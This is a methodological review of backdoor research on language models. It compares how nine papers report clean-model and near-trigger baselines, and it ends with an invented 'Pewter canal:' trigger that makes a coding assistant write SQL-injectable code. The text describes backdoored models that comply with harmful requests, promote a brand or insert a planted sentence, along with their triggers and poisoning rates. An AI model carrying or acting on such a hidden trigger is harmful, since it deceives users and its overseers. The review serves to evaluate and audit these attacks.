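The table below compares nine papers from 2025 and 2026, a convenience sample picked because each paper gives success rates for a payload that is open-ended or that a judge has to recognise. The sample can show which omissions occur, but not how common they are in the field. A dash means no such figure was found in the results for the payload listed.

| Paper | Payload | Clean model, no trigger (C0) | Clean model, trigger (C1) | Backdoored, no trigger (B0) | Backdoored, trigger (B1) | Backdoored, near-trigger (Bn) |
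|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Model Plants the Trigger* | Harmful compliance | – | – | Yes | Yes | Indirectly |
| *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* | Fixed sentence, judged by similarity | – | – | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| *AutoBackdoor* | Recommending a brand | – | Appendix only | – | Yes | – |
| *ELBA-Bench* | Harmful compliance | – | – | Yes | Yes | – |
| Souly and colleagues | Harmful compliance | Zero by choice of prompts | – | Yes | Yes | Yes |
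| Iwahana and colleagues | Harmful compliance | – | – | Yes | Yes | – |
| Wang, Lin and colleagues | Harmful compliance | – | – | Yes | Yes | – |
| *BadEngram* | Harmful compliance | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
| *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* | Insults, refusals | – | Yes | – | Yes | – |

Every paper reports B1, and most also report B0, which shows whether the backdoor stays inactive without its trigger. Results for the clean model are missing most often. Two of the papers need a closer look because it is easy to misread their tables on the clean model.

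### Dashes in the baseline rows

*The Model Plants the Trigger* tests two-turn conversations. The first question is meant to get the model to say the word "dormant", and the second is a harmful request. If the backdoor works, the model complies only when its first answer contained the word.

Each of the four models has a "Baseline" row with an MT-Bench score and dashes in every other column. The two appendix tables for other trigger words have the same dashes, so the paper does not report how often the clean models complied with harmful requests, with or without the word. The researchers evidently had the clean models, since they ran them on MT-Bench. These rates are also meaningful for a clean model, because it will sometimes say "dormant" and sometimes comply.

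The omission weakens the paper's conclusion that the backdoored models keep their original safety behaviour when the trigger is absent. At the lowest poisoning rate, the backdoored Mistral refused every harmful request that followed an ordinary first question. It is doubtful that the original model behaved this way, because an unattacked Mistral-7B-Instruct complied 84% of the time in the BackdoorLLM benchmark. The poisoned data may have made the model much more cautious, as poisoned data did in that benchmark.

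The paper also contains a near-trigger test, though not under that name. Sometimes the model answers a question meant to draw out the word "dormant" without using it, and the backdoor should then stay off. In these cases, Gemma at the lowest poisoning rate refused 82.67% of the harmful requests that followed, compared with 99% after an ordinary first question. The first figure fits 62 refusals in 75 conversations, which would mean 13 harmful replies, against 1 in 100 conversations after ordinary questions.

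That gap is too large to be chance. Part of it may come from the harmful requests, which differed between the two tests. The model may also react to the subject of dormancy, or to related words such as "inactive", and not only to the trigger. Running the clean Gemma on the same conversations would help separate these explanations.

### A similarity score of 0.85

*When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses an emotional style as the trigger. The payload is a fixed sentence saying that humanity should not dominate artificial intelligence. An attack counts as successful if the reply's BERTScore similarity to this sentence exceeds 0.85.

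The researchers applied the 0.85 test to clean models, but only to compare the models' answers to ordinary requests with reference answers. Between 16% and 19% of the models' answers passed. No table shows how often a clean model's replies to emotional requests resembled the attacker's sentence. The researchers already had clean fine-tuned models they could have used to measure this, because one of the defences they tested uses a clean model as a reference.

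In this case the missing number is almost certainly close to zero. One of the comparison attacks failed almost completely, and its replies had an average similarity of about 0.46 to the attacker's sentence, so ordinary replies are far below the threshold. Moving the threshold anywhere between 0.80 and 0.90 changed the success rates by at most 0.05 points.

The test is less reliable for detecting leaks. In one published example, the model correctly rewrites a sentence and then adds the attacker's sentence at the end. If the correct answer were long, the reply's similarity to the attacker's sentence could fall below 0.85, and the reply would count as harmless. The backdoored models scored 0% on ordinary requests, and searching their replies for the attacker's sentence would show whether that figure is right.

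The paper's most informative results on false activation are in a table meant to show that the trigger is emotion, not formatting. The researchers added single features of emotional writing to 500 neutral requests.

| Input | Average success rate | Range over four models |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral request | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| With capital letters | 3.4% | 0.0–13.2% |
| With repeated punctuation | 5.8% | 2.6–8.2% |
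| With emoji | 31.0% | 13.6–54.4% |
| With all three | 45.3% | 23.2–65.6% |
| Full emotional rewrite | 98.4% | 96.6–100% |

A neutral request with emoji triggered the backdoor almost a third of the time, so Liu, Li and colleagues are wrong to conclude that emoji, like the other features, cannot trigger it alone. Whether this counts as false activation depends on whether the attacker regards emoji as emotional. Either way, many ordinary users add emoji to their messages, so the 0% measured on plain requests is a poor guide to how soon someone would discover the backdoor.

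### How each omission misleads

If a paper omits the clean model's rate, readers may attribute to the attack what the model already did. *AutoBackdoor* trains models to recommend McDonald's when a request mentions fast food. Its main tables omit clean rates, but an appendix table on trigger variety shows that the clean LLaMA-3.1-8B already mentioned McDonald's in 33.44% of its replies. The paper describes rates like this as no better than random guessing, but a model does not name a famous restaurant chain at random.

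With only 10 poisoned examples, LLaMA's success rate was 60.67%, which the paper presents as strong performance. Subtracting the clean rate in the appendix leaves about 27 points. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the five attacks tested with 10 poisoned examples had success rates between 30% and 37%. The paper gives no clean rate for Qwen, but if it is similar to LLaMA's, most or all of these attacks had no effect.

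The defence results change as well. Further training on clean data lowered LLaMA's rate from 96.34% to 73.47%. A perfect defence would have lowered it to about 33%, so the training achieved 36% of the possible reduction. Measured against zero, the reduction is about a quarter. The paper also reports success rates of 98% for financial fraud and 99% for political bias, with no clean rate for either.

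*Under the Skin* (2026) explains that trigger-free rates are close to 50% on film reviews because the model is correctly labeling the negative ones. The same reasoning cannot give a base rate for a restaurant recommendation, which has no correct label.

A paper can include a clean model but never test it on the trigger. This omission matters most when the trigger has a strong ordinary meaning, as an emotional one does. If the payload were a hostile tone instead of a fixed sentence, a clean model might produce it because the user had insulted it, and the same response from the backdoored model would be wrongly counted as a success for the attack.

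General benchmark scores show whether a model still answers well, and papers often present them as evidence that a backdoor is stealthy. Gemma's MT-Bench score fell only from 4.51 to 4.48 in an experiment where 17% of harmful requests got through without the trigger word. *AutoBackdoor* also uses MT-Bench to assess behaviour without the trigger, but a model that recommended McDonald's to everyone who asked about restaurants could score just as well. *MetaBackdoor* (2026), whose trigger is the length of the input, infers from nearly unchanged accuracy that the model behaves normally on other inputs. But accuracy on much shorter inputs would not show how the model behaves on inputs just under the length threshold.

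Testing for false activation only on unrelated prompts makes a loosely learned trigger look precise. *ELBA-Bench* reports that, on a task with tweets, the composite attack had a 100% success rate on Llama-2-7B but also activated on 99% of inputs with a false trigger. Most other attacks activated on about 10% of those inputs. Huang and colleagues, who designed the composite attack, had measured a false activation rate of about 2% on a different task.

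A percentage reported without a count can hide how little evidence supports it. In *The Model Plants the Trigger*, Gemma's 100% success rate is based on 25 conversations, so the true rate could be as low as about 87%. The paper also reports that its best questions drew out the trigger word in 100% of 200 trials, but these were five questions asked 40 times each. The trials show that those five questions work, but not that a new question from an attacker would.

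Readers can also use counts to tell when two rates come from different prompts. *AutoBackdoor* reports using 50 test prompts, but many of its rates, such as 15.69% and 60.78%, are possible with 51 prompts and not with 50. *Persistent Jailbreak Backdoor Attack* (2026) tests its own attack on 208 harmful requests and an older attack on a subset of 88 about code and cybercrime. It reports both numbers, so readers can see that the results are not directly comparable.

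The denominator can depend on the replies. To measure hostility to a named person, Hughes and colleagues use a judge that skips replies about anything else. It may score different numbers of replies for the clean and backdoored models, so each rate needs its own count of scored replies.

### When a shorter report is enough

Extra measurements take time and money, and some add little when the payload is a fixed and unusual string. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) reports results for a payload that makes a model output a forbidden resource in four configurations, labelled C00, C01, C10 and C11. Success rates were near zero in the three benign configurations and high only in the fourth, where the trigger was active. It would be enough to report that the clean model produced such a payload in, for example, 0 of 500 replies.

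The emoji result shows that even when the target output is a fixed string, the backdoored model still needs to be tested on inputs without the trigger and on inputs containing something similar to it. When the base rate is zero, these tests don't require a clean model.

A paper that only ranks several attacks on one model, using the same prompts, can also omit the base rate if the trigger phrases have no effect of their own, because subtracting the same number from every success rate doesn't change their order. It still needs the base rate to report how large any effect is or to compare attacks on different models.

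Limited compute is a weaker reason to omit a matched clean model when the models are small. *AutoBackdoor* reports that fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model took about 5.5 minutes on one graphics processor, so a matched clean model would take about as long. Limited compute is a stronger reason when researchers train models from scratch, but even then they can run the unmodified model or an existing clean one on the triggered prompts, which only requires generating and grading the replies.

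### A minimum reporting table

Consider an invented backdoor in a coding assistant. When a request begins with "Pewter canal:", the model writes database code that is open to SQL injection, a flaw that lets outsiders run their own commands on the database. Authors would first state how they measured it:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Trigger rule | The request begins with "Pewter canal:" |
| Judge | A code scanner, which caught 95% of flaws and wrongly flagged 3% of safe replies in a hand-labelled sample from each model |
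| Clean model | Same original model, data and settings, without the poisoned examples |
| Prompts | 400 database tasks not used in training, the same for both models, one reply each |
| Training runs | One per model |

The results follow, with 95% intervals in brackets. The fourth column counts the tasks on which only one of the models produced the payload.

| Input | Clean model | Backdoored model | Only backdoored / only clean | Difference in points |
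|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trigger | 72/400, 18.0% (14.5–22.1) | 84/400, 21.0% (17.3–25.3) | 40 / 28 | 3.0 (−1.0 to 7.0) |
| Full trigger | 76/400, 19.0% (15.5–23.1) | 312/400, 78.0% (73.7–81.8) | 244 / 8 | 59.0 (53.8 to 64.2) |
| "Pewter:" alone | 74/400, 18.5% (15.0–22.6) | 132/400, 33.0% (28.6–37.8) | 82 / 24 | 14.5 (9.7 to 19.3) |
| "Canal:" alone | 70/400, 17.5% (14.1–21.5) | 76/400, 19.0% (15.5–23.1) | 34 / 28 | 1.5 (−2.4 to 5.4) |
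| Whole phrase at the end | 78/400, 19.5% (15.9–23.7) | 298/400, 74.5% (70.0–78.5) | 228 / 8 | 55.0 (49.7 to 60.3) |

The trigger rule lets readers tell which inputs should activate the backdoor. The judge's error rates are the same for both models, so every measured difference between them is 0.92 times the true difference. The choice of clean model rules out ordinary fine-tuning as the cause of a difference. Because there was only one training run, the results apply only to these two models.

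Without the trigger, the clean model writes vulnerable code on 18% of tasks. The backdoored model's rate is 3 points higher, but the interval for the difference includes zero, so the result shows only that any leak is probably no larger than 7 points. If the models continued to disagree on 17% of tasks, reliably detecting a real leak of 3 points would take about 1,500 tasks.

The full trigger hardly changes the clean model's rate, so the phrase has no noticeable effect without the backdoor. The success rate is 78%. The backdoor accounts for 59 points of that, or about 64 after correcting for the scanner's mistakes. On 8 tasks, the clean model wrote the flaw and the backdoored model did not, so the backdoor rarely prevented one.

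"Pewter:" alone adds 14.5 points, and the interval is well above zero. A company that sells pewter tableware could run into this false activation without knowing anything about the attack. "Canal:" alone adds 1.5 points, which could be due to chance, so the model seems to have linked the payload mainly to the first word.

The last row shows that the phrase works almost as well at the end of a request. This counts as false activation under the stated rule, but few people would type those two words together by accident. The result matters more to an auditor, who can look for the trigger by adding candidate phrases at either end of a prompt.
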